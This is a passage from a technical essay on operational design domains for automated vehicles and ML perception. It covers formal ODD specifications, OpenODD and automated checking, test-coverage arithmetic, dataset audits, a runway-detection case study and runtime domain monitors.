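Shakeri's formalisation has the same structure in different notation. It starts from the operational domain, which contains every combination of values that the attributes could take. An interpretation, which corresponds to *a*, assigns each attribute a value at a given time and place. The current operational domain (COD) is the combination that holds where the vehicle is now. An ODD specification is a finite collection of statements, each comparing an attribute with a value, and the ODD is the set of combinations that satisfy them. That set can be infinite, since speed alone can take infinitely many values, so a developer writes rules instead of listing the permitted cases.

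By these definitions, the COD belongs to the ODD exactly when the specification φ is true of the COD. To check whether the shuttle is inside its domain, a computer has to obtain one list of values and evaluate φ on it. Obtaining the list is harder, because sensors can be wrong about the road (the problem of runtime monitoring).

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, although the grammar in the paper can already express them. It allows "and" and "not", so "if the road is wet, then the speed is at most 30" can be written as "it is not the case that the road is wet and the speed is above 30". The omission of time, which Shakeri acknowledges, is more serious. A formula that uses only present values cannot express SAE's allowance for brief lapses in the weather or the lane markings. The developer would have to add an attribute that records how long the lapse has lasted.

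Research on software that adjusts itself while running uses a broader definition. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines the ODD of any computing system as a set of pairs. Each pair joins a context with a level of usefulness that the system provides in it, and must satisfy the requirements, constraints and context for which engineers built the system. In the paper's example, a network of battery-powered sensors can deliver 30 packets of data a second when interference is weak but only 10 when it is strongest. As with the shuttle's speed on wet roads, the acceptable value of one quantity depends on another.

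Weyns and Andersson hold that every system's design gives it an ODD, even if nobody has written it down, and that completely defining a real system's ODD is often difficult or impossible. On this view, φ is the developer's attempt to describe a boundary that already exists. If a shuttle brakes badly at 28 km/h on wet leaves, φ is wrong about that shuttle, because the situation still satisfies φ. The developer needs tests to find such errors, because logic can establish only whether a situation satisfies the formula.

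### OpenODD and automatic checking

Developers, cities and regulators can compare formulas only if they write them in a common format. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* points out that taxonomies such as ISO 34503 rely on natural language and provide no standard way for computers to exchange definitions. ASAM designed OpenODD to provide one. Its concept paper offered two trial notations. One borrowed from OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's language for describing test scenarios, and would express the shuttle's wet-road rule roughly as `keep(surface == wet => speed <= 30kph)`. The other worked like a database query that selects all the situations in the domain, with statements such as "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain".

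A project to turn the concept into a standard began in August 2022, and ASAM released OpenODD 1.0.0, the current version, on 3 April 2025. The standard centres on a data model that doesn't depend on any one file format. Users can write a definition in YAML (a fairly readable plain-text format), in a spreadsheet or in OpenSCENARIO's language, and translate it between formats. They can describe the target and current operational domains in the same way as the ODD.

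Companies have started to use OpenODD. Iggulden (2026), in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026*, reports a presentation by Andreas Richter of Volkswagen on its use at MOIA America, Volkswagen's autonomous-driving affiliate. Richter said that the industry is still not always clear about the difference between an ODD, a taxonomy, a service area and a scenario. OpenODD alone cannot settle such disagreements because it works with any taxonomy, so two companies can both write valid files and mean different things by "urban". Iggulden also describes work with SAE on an ODD taxonomy, J3259, and an ASAM roadmap for 2026 that includes a common ontology (a shared set of concepts and the relations between them).

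Once a definition is in a machine-readable format, software can check it. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates YAML descriptions of an ODD and a COD into logic and passes them to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The tool is not yet fully aligned with OpenODD's version of YAML. The paper's example is a parking assistant that needs a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes spaces that have a puddle or snow on the surface and are also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Z3 finds no solution for a snow-covered 13-metre space on the shoulder of a curve, so that situation is outside the ODD. Snow alone would not have excluded the space, which someone skimming the list of unsupported conditions could easily miss.

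Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against a domain with 1,000 variables, and the checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. The tool can also check whether any situation could satisfy the ODD. This catches a definition that contradicts itself completely but can miss a partial contradiction. If someone added a rule that the shuttle must drive at 35 km/h or more on wet roads, no wet road would be inside the domain, yet the definition would pass because dry roads still satisfy it. To find the contradiction, an engineer would have to check wet roads specifically.

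Z3 looks for any values that make the formula true, so if the description of a situation leaves out the road surface, Z3 could assign it the value "dry" and report that the situation fits the domain. It is safer to check whether any possible value of the missing attribute would make the formula false.

### Conditions that a definition does not mention

The shuttle's developer wrote no rule for smoke, so the definition mode determines whether a smoky street is inside the domain. ISO includes the mode in its format, and ASAM explains it in detail. Anything the definition does not mention is outside the domain in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode. A blank definition therefore permits nothing in restrictive mode and everything in the vocabulary in permissive mode. According to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), an OpenODD author can set the mode for the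 whole definition or for individual attributes.

ASAM recommends restrictive mode as the overall setting. One of its trial notations does this by holding every unmentioned attribute at its default value, which adds the clause "smoke = none" to φ for the shuttle. This works for smoke, which has an obvious default, but not for lane width. ASAM advises authors to give numerical limits in either mode, since a permissive definition that omits lane width implies that an ordinary vehicle can drive in a lane 1.5 metres wide.

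The template in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* rejects definitions that omit certain attributes. Whoever writes a definition must specify whether traffic drives on the left or the right, because the template has no default for this. But lane width defaults to 2.7 metres, so a definition can be complete even if its writer never considered lane width.

Shakeri adopts what the paper calls a permissive assumption, under which a specification that leaves out an attribute allows all of its values. According to the paper, a developer might leave out smoke because the vehicle cannot detect it or because the sensors work equally well in it. The permissive assumption allows smoke in both cases, although leaving it out is dangerous in the first and reasonable in the second. That seems a good reason to prefer restrictive mode for a vehicle.

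For a description of a place, the cautious choice is the opposite. ASAM compares a city whose definition rules out lorries but does not mention cyclists with a vehicle that cannot handle cyclists. It concludes that cyclists may appear, so the vehicle must not drive itself there. If the city's definition were restrictive, a computer would treat the city as having no cyclists and could approve the vehicle. Anyone comparing a vehicle's ODD with a target operational domain therefore needs to know whether each is permissive or restrictive.

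### Four situations for the shuttle

In each situation, the shuttle is on a two-lane urban road in daylight. The last two columns give the formula's result. In restrictive mode, the formula also includes the clause "smoke = none".

| Situation | Speed (km/h) | Rain (mm/h) | Surface | Smoke | Restrictive | Permissive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear street at noon | 45 | 0 | Dry | None | Inside | Inside |
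| Light shower | 40 | 1 | Wet | None | Outside | Outside |
| Smoke from a burning skip | 45 | 0 | Dry | Present | Outside | Inside |
| Power line fallen across the lane | 45 | 0 | Dry | None | Inside | Inside |

During the shower, the rain and the speed are each within their limits, but the shuttle is outside its domain because 40 km/h is too fast for a wet road. It can get back inside by slowing to 30 km/h. If the rain rose above 2.5 mm/h, slowing down would not help.

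Restrictive mode works as intended for smoke. Because the vocabulary has an attribute for smoke, the mode can supply the rule that the developer left out, and a shuttle with a smoke sensor can apply it.

The vocabulary has no attribute for fallen power lines. In restrictive mode the developer's document puts the power line outside the domain along with everything else it does not mention, but the formula still comes out true. Call the clear street *w*₁ and the same street with the power line *w*₂. The two differ only in a way that no attribute records, so

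*a*(*w*₁) = *a*(*w*₂), and therefore φ(*a*(*w*₁)) = φ(*a*(*w*₂)).

The second equation holds for every formula the developer could write with these attributes. Any rule strict enough to exclude the street with the power line would also exclude the clear street. Perfect sensors for all seven attributes wouldn't change this, because the description function discards the power line before the formula is applied. The shuttle might still stop if its ordinary obstacle detection found the power line, but the domain check would not have helped.

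ASAM quotes an argument for restrictive mode from MUSICC, a British project that catalogued test scenarios. MUSICC argues that a restrictive definition makes clear that conditions missing from the vocabulary are outside the ODD. That fits SAE's definition, since nobody is likely to have "specifically designed" a system for something unforeseen. The argument is sound as to what the developer claims to have designed, but a restrictive definition does not enable the vehicle to notice an unforeseen condition. It could also make the safety claim hard to refute, because after any accident with an unusual cause the developer could say that the vehicle had been outside its domain.

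The developer could add "cable on the road: yes or no" to the vocabulary. The two streets would then have different descriptions, and a shuttle able to detect cables could tell them apart. According to ASAM, anything missing from the vocabulary is outside the domain in both modes, but the modes treat it differently once someone adds it. In restrictive mode, fallen cables stay outside until the developer writes a rule to permit them. In permissive mode, they move inside as soon as the vocabulary includes them, even though nobody has changed the shuttle or tested it near a cable.

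A more ambitious addition would be an attribute for "anything not on this list". The formula could then exclude the power line, which restrictive mode already excludes on paper. But to give that attribute a value, the shuttle would have to detect things that nobody had described to it.

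## From permitted conditions to data and tests for perception

The shuttle's formula φ specifies where the vehicle may drive, and the developer needs a pedestrian detector that works there. Nobody can derive the detector from φ, but the attributes in φ give the developer a list of situations to photograph, simulate and test.

### From attributes to scenarios

In ISO's terms, a domain is a set of conditions, such as an urban road in light rain. A scenario adds the behaviour of other road users and triggering events, and may include how the automated vehicle should respond. Under ISO 34503, a developer analyses the ODD to create a set of scenarios, chooses behaviours, including undesired ones, from a library, and gradually replaces verbal descriptions with exact values that a simulator or test track can reproduce.

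One scenario for the shuttle might be a dry urban road in daylight, a speed of 50 km/h, and a child stepping out from behind a parked van. The braking formula gives a braking distance of about 14 metres if μ is 0.7, and if the system needs half a second to react, the shuttle travels another 7 metres first. The detector therefore has to find the child from at least 21 metres away. On a wet road, where φ limits the speed to 30 km/h, the same calculation with μ at 0.4 gives 13 metres, so the speed limit in the ODD makes the detector's task easier.

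The distance also fixes how large the child appears. In a simple camera model, an object of height *H* at distance *Z* has a height in the image of

*h* = *fH* / *Z*

where *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels. With *f* at 1,000, a child 1.1 metres tall at 21 metres is about 52 pixels high. The developer now knows to collect images of children that size, partly hidden by vehicles, on dry and wet roads in daylight.

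In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) say such a requirement should list what the system must perceive about a pedestrian, such as pose, movement and activity, and the features that may affect detection, such as illumination, occlusion and clothing. It should also give a detection range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing. These limits come from an analysis of how likely a wrong perception is to cause a crash.

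### Tests inside, outside and at the boundary

ISO says developers can use the ODD definition to decide whether a test scenario lies inside the domain, outside it or at its boundary. For the shuttle on a wet road, 20 km/h is well inside the domain, 30 km/h is at the boundary because it is the highest permitted speed, and 31 km/h is outside.

The shuttle should drive correctly in tests inside the domain, while in tests outside it the system should not activate, or should stop driving in a controlled way if it is already active. ISO considers the outside tests important because they check that nobody can use the system in situations for which it was not designed. If a developer ran only inside tests, a shuttle with an excellent detector could still set off in a snowstorm.

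Sorting the tests this way is optional under ISO 34503, which uses the word "can". The standard does require developers to compare the test scenarios with the ODD definition and analyse how much of the test space the scenarios cover. The measured coverage depends heavily on what the developer counts.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose a domain has ten attributes and the developer divides each into four values, such as four bands of rainfall. Choosing one value for each attribute gives 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 combinations. Few developers could stage that many tests, so a common compromise is to include every pair of values from different attributes in at least one test.

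Ten attributes with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for 720 in total. A single test sets all ten attributes, so it covers 45 of the 720.

| What the tests must include | Number to cover | Covered by one test | Fewest tests conceivable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every pair of values | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| Every triple of values | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
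| Every full combination | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Twenty-eight tests are enough to cover every pair of values among the ten attributes. A standard arrangement of 16 tests covers every pair among five four-valued attributes. In those 16 tests, attributes 6 to 10 can copy the values of attributes 1 to 5, in order. This misses only the pairs in which an attribute and its copy have different values. Twelve more tests cover those pairs, each using one value for all of attributes 1 to 5 and a different value for all of attributes 6 to 10. Replacing any impossible combinations usually takes a few extra tests.

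Pair coverage is an easy way to check that the developer has not overlooked any combination of two listed conditions. For example, the count would show if nobody had tested the detector at dusk in the rain.

The 28 tests are much less informative about dangers that arise only when three conditions combine, because they can cover at most 28 × 120 = 3,360 of the 7,680 triples, or 44 per cent. A detector that fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian wears dark clothing could pass every test.

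Coverage is also a poor measure of how often the detector fails. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than one image in a hundred under a given pair of conditions, a developer needs 299 independent images with no failures, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> is just under 0.05. Any two attributes have 16 pairs of values, so testing every pair this way takes at least 16 × 299 = 4,784 images, and more if the images resemble one another. In *Simulation-based Performance Evaluation of 3D Object Detection Methods with Deep Learning*, Patel and Jung (2025) simulated 21 weather conditions and produced 547 frames of data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This is an average of 26 frames per condition. Even if a detector made no mistakes on 26 independent frames, that would still be consistent with a failure rate of 11 per cent.

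Dividing an attribute into bands also assumes that the system will behave similarly on all inputs within a band. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki take this practice from ordinary software testing, where engineers choose the divisions with that aim. For a neural network, nobody can be sure that two images taken in 1 mm/h of rain will produce similar behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki also want coverage to depend on risk, with more data for the inputs on which a mistake would do most harm, because a plain count of pairs gives the same weight to a child in the road and an empty lane. Hawkins suggests starting with coarse divisions and refining them where the extra detail affects the vehicle. This seems sensible, although the developer has to notice the effect first.

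Attributes also leave out the relations between road users. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares these relations in Argoverse, a collection of driving data, and in scenes from the CARLA simulator. A pattern in which four road users interact at an intersection and one cuts out appears in 8.2 per cent of the Argoverse scenes and 0.3 per cent of the CARLA scenes. One vehicle following another is more common in CARLA (42.3 per cent against 31.8). A developer could cover every pair of weather and road conditions in such a simulator and still rarely test the harder intersection pattern.

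### Auditing the data

The comparison that ISO requires for tests is just as useful for training data, but many datasets don't record the conditions under which they were collected. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) worked around this for a planned urban truck dataset in Darmstadt, Germany. They took the GPS tracks of existing datasets, looked up the surrounding roads in OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and compared them with the roads in their target area.

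Roundabouts leave trucks little room to manoeuvre. Kroth and colleagues found four in nuScenes, a widely used dataset of 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and ten in TruckScenes, which has 747 scenes recorded from a truck. Within 10 kilometres of central Darmstadt, they found 33 roundabouts that trucks can use and 49 tram crossings. A good score on nuScenes is therefore weak evidence of how well a perception system will handle roundabouts in Darmstadt. The counts don't show how many useful images each roundabout provides, but the team can use them to decide where to drive next.

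The method works best for attributes that appear on a map. Datasets rarely label roadworks, and Kroth and colleagues know of no database for looking them up afterwards. They could estimate past weather from meteorological models, but the estimates may differ from the conditions the vehicle encountered. Most datasets label other road users better than anything else, but a team planning a recording cannot arrange for them to be present.

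*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, marks which datasets include night, rain, fog, snow, glare and wet roads. It also warns that many models perform well in ordinary conditions but fail disproportionately when the light changes or rain and snow disturb the sensor. A tick in the "rain" column shows only that a dataset contains some rain, not the rainfall rate or how many pedestrians were out in it.

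### When heavier snow gives better scores

Once the data exist, a developer can report results for each condition separately, so an average over all conditions no longer hides a weakness at night. But a score for one condition can also mislead, as Yang and Bos (2026) found in *Beyond the Snowflakes* when they measured how well lidar detects cars in snow.

Yang and Bos tested five detectors on two datasets. WADS-3D, which they introduced, has 4,100 labelled frames and 30,104 labelled cars from very snowy roads in northern Michigan. The other dataset, from Canada, has 7,000 frames from a different sensor. They grouped the frames by the number of lidar points that came from falling snow and calculated each detector's average precision in each group. On both datasets, detection tended to improve as the snow got heavier.

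When Yang and Bos filtered out the snow points, average precision on WADS-3D rose by 6.72 per cent and the upward trend remained, so falling snow was not helping detection. The trend arose because cars in the snowier groups returned more lidar points. On WADS-3D, the correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.820, while the distance to the cars showed no significant trend. Yang and Bos think that settled snow makes a car bulkier and scatters the laser light back more evenly than smooth paint does.

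A developer who saw only the scores might extend the ODD to heavier snow. That would be a mistake if the benefit comes from snow lying on parked cars and the shuttle meets pedestrians, whom the study did not test. Yang and Bos leave to future work whether smaller objects benefit from snow. Reporting by condition is still useful, but the report should also include properties of the objects, such as distance and number of lidar points, which are not attributes of the ODD.

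### Two descriptions of the same domain

Permitted conditions such as daylight and light rain describe the street, but a detector's input is an array of numbers. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines separate domains for different levels of a system. The aircraft has one, the component that contains the machine learning has another, and the trained model inside that component may have a third. For optical sensors, the parameters can include brightness, contrast and blur.

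In their example, a component has to work during takeoff at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Its designers have too little data from below sea level to train a model there, so they limit the model to altitudes at or above sea level. A takeoff from an airfield 500 feet below sea level is inside the component's domain but outside the model's, so something other than the model has to handle it. Sea level is also at the edge of the model's altitude range but inside the component's, so the two need different boundary tests.

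Converting conditions into properties of an image is harder than dividing up a range of altitudes. Light rain may lower the contrast, but so may fog or a dirty lens. A photograph taken in light rain under an even grey sky may be clearer than one taken on a dry road with the sun in the lens. A developer cannot calculate, from a limit such as "below 2.5 mm/h", a range of contrast values that contains exactly the images taken in light rain. They can measure the contrast of many rainy images and set a range from them, but the range depends on which images they collected.

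The problem of the fallen power line recurs at this level. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that satisfy every listed parameter but would have been outside the domain if its writers had listed one more. For example, an image of the power line could have normal brightness, contrast and blur.

### A worked refinement: landing an aircraft

Some tasks allow a much closer match between the two descriptions. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an aircraft that uses a camera in its nose to find the runway. The paper deals with the first of the system's three stages, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway. The second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and the third uses a conventional calculation to work out the aircraft's position from the corners.

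Cappi and colleagues start with six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and orientation. The permitted ranges of these numbers define what they call the generic landing approach cone.

| Parameter | Permitted range |
| --- | --- |
| Distance to the aiming point, measured along the runway's centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Sideways angle of the approach path | −4° to 4° |
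| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway heading) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll (wings tilted) | −10° to 10° |

The aiming point is a marked spot 300 metres beyond the start of the runway. With six ranges, a tester can list every extreme case, because choosing the top or bottom of each range gives 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations.

Geometry then carries the ranges into the image. If **X** is the position of a runway corner in the world, its position **u** in the image satisfies

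*s***u** = *K* [*R* | **t**] **X**

The matrix [*R* | **t**] depends on the aircraft's position and orientation and converts the corner's position into coordinates centred on the camera. The matrix *K* depends on the camera, including its focal length, and *s* is a scale factor that accounts for distance. Applying the calculation across the permitted ranges gives all the places in the image where the runway can appear. For example, the limits on pitch keep the runway away from the very top and bottom.

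The runway's size in the image follows in the same way. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from 3 nautical miles (5,556 metres) by a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, is about 16 pixels wide. Cappi and colleagues observe that most of the boxes in their dataset cover more than 25 × 25 pixels, which they consider large enough for a person to detect the runway. If a developer set a minimum width of 25 pixels on this basis, the runway would be wide enough only within 3,600 metres, or 1.9 nautical miles. The developer would then have to fit a longer lens or shorten the approach cone, and shortening the cone would change the domain in which the aircraft may use the system.

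Cappi and colleagues made several changes of this kind. An object detector cannot easily tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on, so they restricted the domain to approaches in which the aircraft is within the cone of only one runway. They also required the whole runway to be visible and to have the "piano", a standard pattern of stripes near its start. They later restricted the domain to clear daylight because they generated most of their images with Google Earth Studio, which could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights. Adding images from Microsoft Flight Simulator then removed the need for that restriction.

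Even with so few parameters, the restrictions interact. At the minimum distance of 0.08 nautical miles, or 148 metres, from the aiming point, the aircraft has passed the start of the runway, so a forward-facing camera can no longer see the whole runway. The visibility rule therefore excludes the last part of the approach that the table permits.

The dataset must also meet four quality requirements: its sources must suit the purpose, it must cover the domain, its distribution must match the one specified, and its labels must be accurate. Cappi and colleagues checked coverage and distribution by plotting aircraft positions, airports and box sizes for the training and test images. They found few large boxes, which could weaken the detector close to the runway. They left for later the question of whether synthetic images represent real ones well enough.

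### What an audit of the landing data found

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked the same dataset against the approach cone, a set of numerical ranges that engineers had written for this task. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64 per cent, were inside it. They could not check weather or light because the files do not record them. Such a mismatch would be harder to find on a city street, where fewer conditions are defined numerically.

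They removed the images outside the cone, trained a small detector and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too loosely or added a false one. The detector erred on about 20 per cent of the images. Their figures give an error rate of about 20 per cent inside the cone and 22 per cent outside, so whether an image lay inside the cone, where the system should work, hardly predicted whether the detector would fail in this experiment.

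Properties of the image mattered far more. Dario and colleagues altered the test images but left the recorded positions unchanged, so each altered image was as far inside the cone as the original. The detector erred on 62 per cent of images under the heaviest defocus blur and on 82 per cent under the heaviest random noise. To exclude such images, a developer needs limits on the data as well as on the flight path, and a separate monitor to apply those limits in flight.

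### Why a city street refines less neatly

The landing refinement works because aviation authorities have standardised much of what the camera sees. A runway is a flat, four-sided, stationary surface with known coordinates and prescribed markings, so six numbers are enough to describe the aircraft's position and orientation relative to it. A description of a street needs the position, direction, height and posture of every pedestrian, and the number of pedestrians varies.

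Cappi and colleagues could also exclude the difficult cases by allowing only one relevant runway and no occlusion. The shuttle's developer cannot limit the domain to single pedestrians in full view, because a child hidden behind a van is the case that matters most.

Developers can describe some features of a street with numbers. The calculation that gave 52 pixels for a child at 21 metres uses the same geometry as the runway, and developers can express occlusion as the percentage of the body that is hidden. But Czarnecki and Salay's list of features also includes clothing, which has no natural scale. Testers can include coats, costumes and umbrellas, but without limits like −10° and 10°, they can't tell when they have covered the full range.

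Even a runway is hard to specify fully. Cappi and colleagues asked which features a person needs to recognise one, and listed its shape, clear edges and main markings. But the markings are not visible from far away, and a stretch of motorway has much the same shape and edges. They propose a second list of things whose presence should rule a runway out, such as cars and traffic signs, to be built up partly from the detector's own false alarms. Specifying a runway then starts to look like specifying a pedestrian, with each rule needing another to cover its exceptions.

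### The domain in a safety argument

In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020), Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues begin with how hard it is to argue that a self-driving vehicle's safety case is complete. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. An ODD narrows this argument, but the developer must then also argue that the vehicle will not leave the ODD. The paper gives four general strategies for doing so.

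They recommend writing the ODD with its uses in mind. A use case, such as a particular kind of trip, combines several operating conditions and can provide the strategy for staying within them. If the ODD has the same structure as the use cases, the developer can match one system to several uses and release new versions without rebuilding the whole argument.

A later paper, *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and Törngren, 2026), uses the ODD to secure the models and assumptions behind a quantitative safety argument. The ODD is well suited to this. A figure for how often pedestrians step into the road, for example, holds only for roads like those where someone measured it, and an ODD can keep the vehicle on such roads. But the argument still needs evidence that the detector works on those roads, including a standard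 for what counts as a correct detection.

### Partial specifications

ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, which allows exactly one output for each permitted input. Salay and Czarnecki would instead ask developers of learned components for dataset requirements and the strongest *partial* specification of the component's behaviour. A partial specification rules out some outputs but may allow several for the same input.

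Salay and Czarnecki estimate the value of a specification by checking which of the software methods recommended in ISO 26262 are usable with and without one. About half of the testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them, apply without any specification. With one, 97 per cent apply, even if nobody can interpret the network's internal workings.

An especially useful kind of partial specification is an invariance, which is a change to the input that should leave the output the same. If *g* is the change and *h* the detector, the requirement is

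*h*(*g*(*x*)) = *h*(*x*) for every image *x*.

A tester can derive many such changes from the attributes of an ODD. A pedestrian at noon is still a pedestrian in the late afternoon or in light snow, so a tester can change the lighting or add snow to an image and compare the outputs for the two versions. If they differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the right answer for either image. Other changes should alter the output predictably. If a detector draws boxes around objects, shifting the image ten pixels to the right should shift every box by the same amount.

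A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies these rules, because it gives the same output in all light and weather and never reports a pedestrian who is impossibly tall. To rule it out, the specification needs a *sufficient* condition, meaning a description such that anything fitting it must count as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki offer a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, but note that nobody can fully specify legs and heads either. They suggest modelling the body as a flexible arrangement of parts. People can inspect such a model and a computer can match it to an image, although the computer still learns part of it from examples.

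A developer can also require less of the perception system. Salay and Czarnecki describe a backup rule that treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian whenever the network is unsure. The shuttle would sometimes be needlessly careful around a wheeled bin, but it would no longer depend on telling bins from people. They suggest that it may be possible to specify completely how to separate objects from non-objects. Spanfelner and colleagues would probably disagree, given their example of a radar that may mistake a gully cover for a car.

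### The correct output for each input

Developers get the correct outputs one image at a time. For the synthetic runway images, the generator computes where the four corners appear in the picture from their known locations. Simulators can do the same for any pedestrian that someone has modelled. For a photograph of a real street, a person usually has to decide what to label and where to draw the box. For the soldier carrying a kayak overhead, the labeller must decide whether the box includes the kayak. Written instructions can settle that case, but other cases, such as a person inside a carnival dragon, will need further instructions.

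The function *f*\* assigns every image its right answer, and *X*<sub>*D*</sub> is the set of images that can arise inside the domain. Each label gives the value of *f*\* for one image in *X*<sub>*D*</sub>. The ODD helps the developer choose which images to label, and an invariance can extend a label to altered copies of the same image. The remaining images have no label, so the shuttle relies on whatever the network has generalised from the labelled ones.

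## Detecting that the vehicle has left its domain

Tests in daylight and light rain are evidence about the shuttle only when it drives in those conditions. The shuttle therefore needs an ODD monitor, a function that determines during operation whether conditions are inside the domain. Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as using the vehicle's own sensor measurements to check the current operational domain against the ODD specification, which for the shuttle is the formula φ.

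Those measurements can be wrong. Let *x* be the true values of the attributes and *x̂* the shuttle's estimates of them. The shuttle is inside its domain when φ(*x*) is true, but the monitor can compute only φ(*x̂*). The monitor misses an exit if φ(*x̂*) is true while the shuttle is outside its domain, and raises a false alarm if φ(*x̂*) is false while the shuttle is inside.

Developers can reduce missed exits by accepting more false alarms. Suppose the shuttle's rain gauge can be wrong by up to 0.5 mm/h in either direction. The limit is 2.5 mm/h, so the gauge may show 2.3 when the true rate is 2.8, and the monitor misses the exit. If the developer sets the alarm at 2.0, the monitor catches every exit but may raise false alarms in any rain between 1.5 and 2.5 mm/h. Shakeri leaves measurement error to future work, along with more basic questions such as whether to treat an object on the road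 as a point or to give it a radius.

### How long a lapse has to last

A note in J3016 lets the ADS determine when briefly unsuitable weather or missing lane markings require fallback. This is reasonable, since a car that stopped at every short stretch of worn markings would be a hazard. But it means that the written ODD does not fully define the boundary. Two vehicles with identical ODDs will behave differently if one can continue without markings for one second and the other for five, which at 50 km/h is 14 and 69 metres of road.

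An averaging period has the same effect. The shuttle's rain limit applies to a ten-minute average. If steady rain of 12 mm/h begins after a dry spell, the average takes just over two minutes to reach the limit of 2.5 mm/h. By then the shuttle has driven about a kilometre at its wet-road limit of 30 km/h, all of it inside the domain as defined. A one-minute average would reach the limit after 12.5 seconds, but it would also react to a burst of rain that ended half a minute later.

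### Maps, sensors and weather feeds

The simplest monitor is a geofence, which checks whether the vehicle's position lies inside a boundary on a digital map. The same map can supply the road type and the number of lanes. The monitor can also use the vehicle's route to calculate the distance to the boundary. At 50 km/h, a boundary one kilometre ahead is 72 seconds away, which is enough time to choose another road.

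A geofence fails when the position is wrong or the map is out of date. The developer can allow for a position error of 10 metres by drawing the fence 10 metres inside the true limit. The developer can't allow for an old map in this way, because a crew may have dug up a street anywhere in the area this morning.

Direct sensors measure a physical quantity, such as the vehicle's speed or the light level, and the monitor compares the reading with a limit. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors that check explicit rules in this way. These monitors fail when the sensor measures something slightly different from the condition that matters. A thermometer in the bumper measures the temperature of the air around it and cannot detect ice on the road ahead. A rain sensor on the windscreen cannot measure how much water has collected under the next bridge. Such sensors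 also tend to register a change in the weather only once the vehicle is in it.

Forecasts, weather-station readings and official alerts can give a developer earlier notice, and it can restrict or stop the service when they pass some limit. During one storm, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, so the warning in effect served as an ODD monitor for the whole fleet.

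These weather feeds were not made for cars. Waymo (2022) explained that weather stations are typically at airports, and that conditions can differ even between San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. One station in Santa Clara county is on a mountaintop at 3,553 feet, while most clouds in the Bay Area are between 1,500 and 2,500 feet, so it can't measure fog on the streets below. Waymo built its own weather map in response. A better map can provide readings closer to the vehicle, but rainfall is still only a proxy for the state of the road.

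### Learned monitors

No simple instrument detects conditions such as roadworks or a flooded lane, but a developer can train a classifier on labelled images to estimate the probability that a camera image shows a given condition. The monitor raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. A vision-language model, which answers questions about an image, could do the same job without a separate training set for each condition, though its answer would still be a learned estimate.

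A learned monitor has the same weakness as the detector it protects. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising roadworks, so the monitor also has to generalise from examples. If it uses the same camera as the pedestrian detector, mud on the lens can hide a pedestrian and a flooded lane at the same time.

Torfah, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy*, learn the domain's boundary automatically from simulations. They treat the driving system as a black box, simulate it in many situations and record whether it stayed safe in each. They use these runs to train a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations, whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. They then search for cases the monitor predicts wrongly, add these to the training data and train a new monitor.

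"Monitorable" in the title means that the monitor may use only what the system can observe while running. For example, the shuttle that brakes badly at 28 km/h on wet leaves doesn't have the simulator's value for how slippery the road is, so a learned monitor would have to work from signals such as speed and wheel slip. It might learn that slip at more than 20 km/h tends to come before a failed stop, which could let it catch a danger that the written formula φ allows.

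The resulting domain describes where the system is safe in simulation, while SAE's describes where the developer designed it to work. It also depends on the simulator. If nobody modelled wet leaves, the monitor has no training examples of them.

### Why unfamiliar data and an ODD exit are different events

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs unlike the data on which a model was trained. Such a method can fail as an ODD monitor, even if the developer chose the training data to represent the domain, because it may flag unfamiliar images from inside the domain and miss familiar-looking images from outside it.

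| | Inside the shuttle's ODD | Outside the shuttle's ODD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the training images | Dry street at noon | Wet street, with the shuttle doing 40 km/h |
| Unlike the training images | Person in a carnival dragon on a dry street at noon | Snowstorm |

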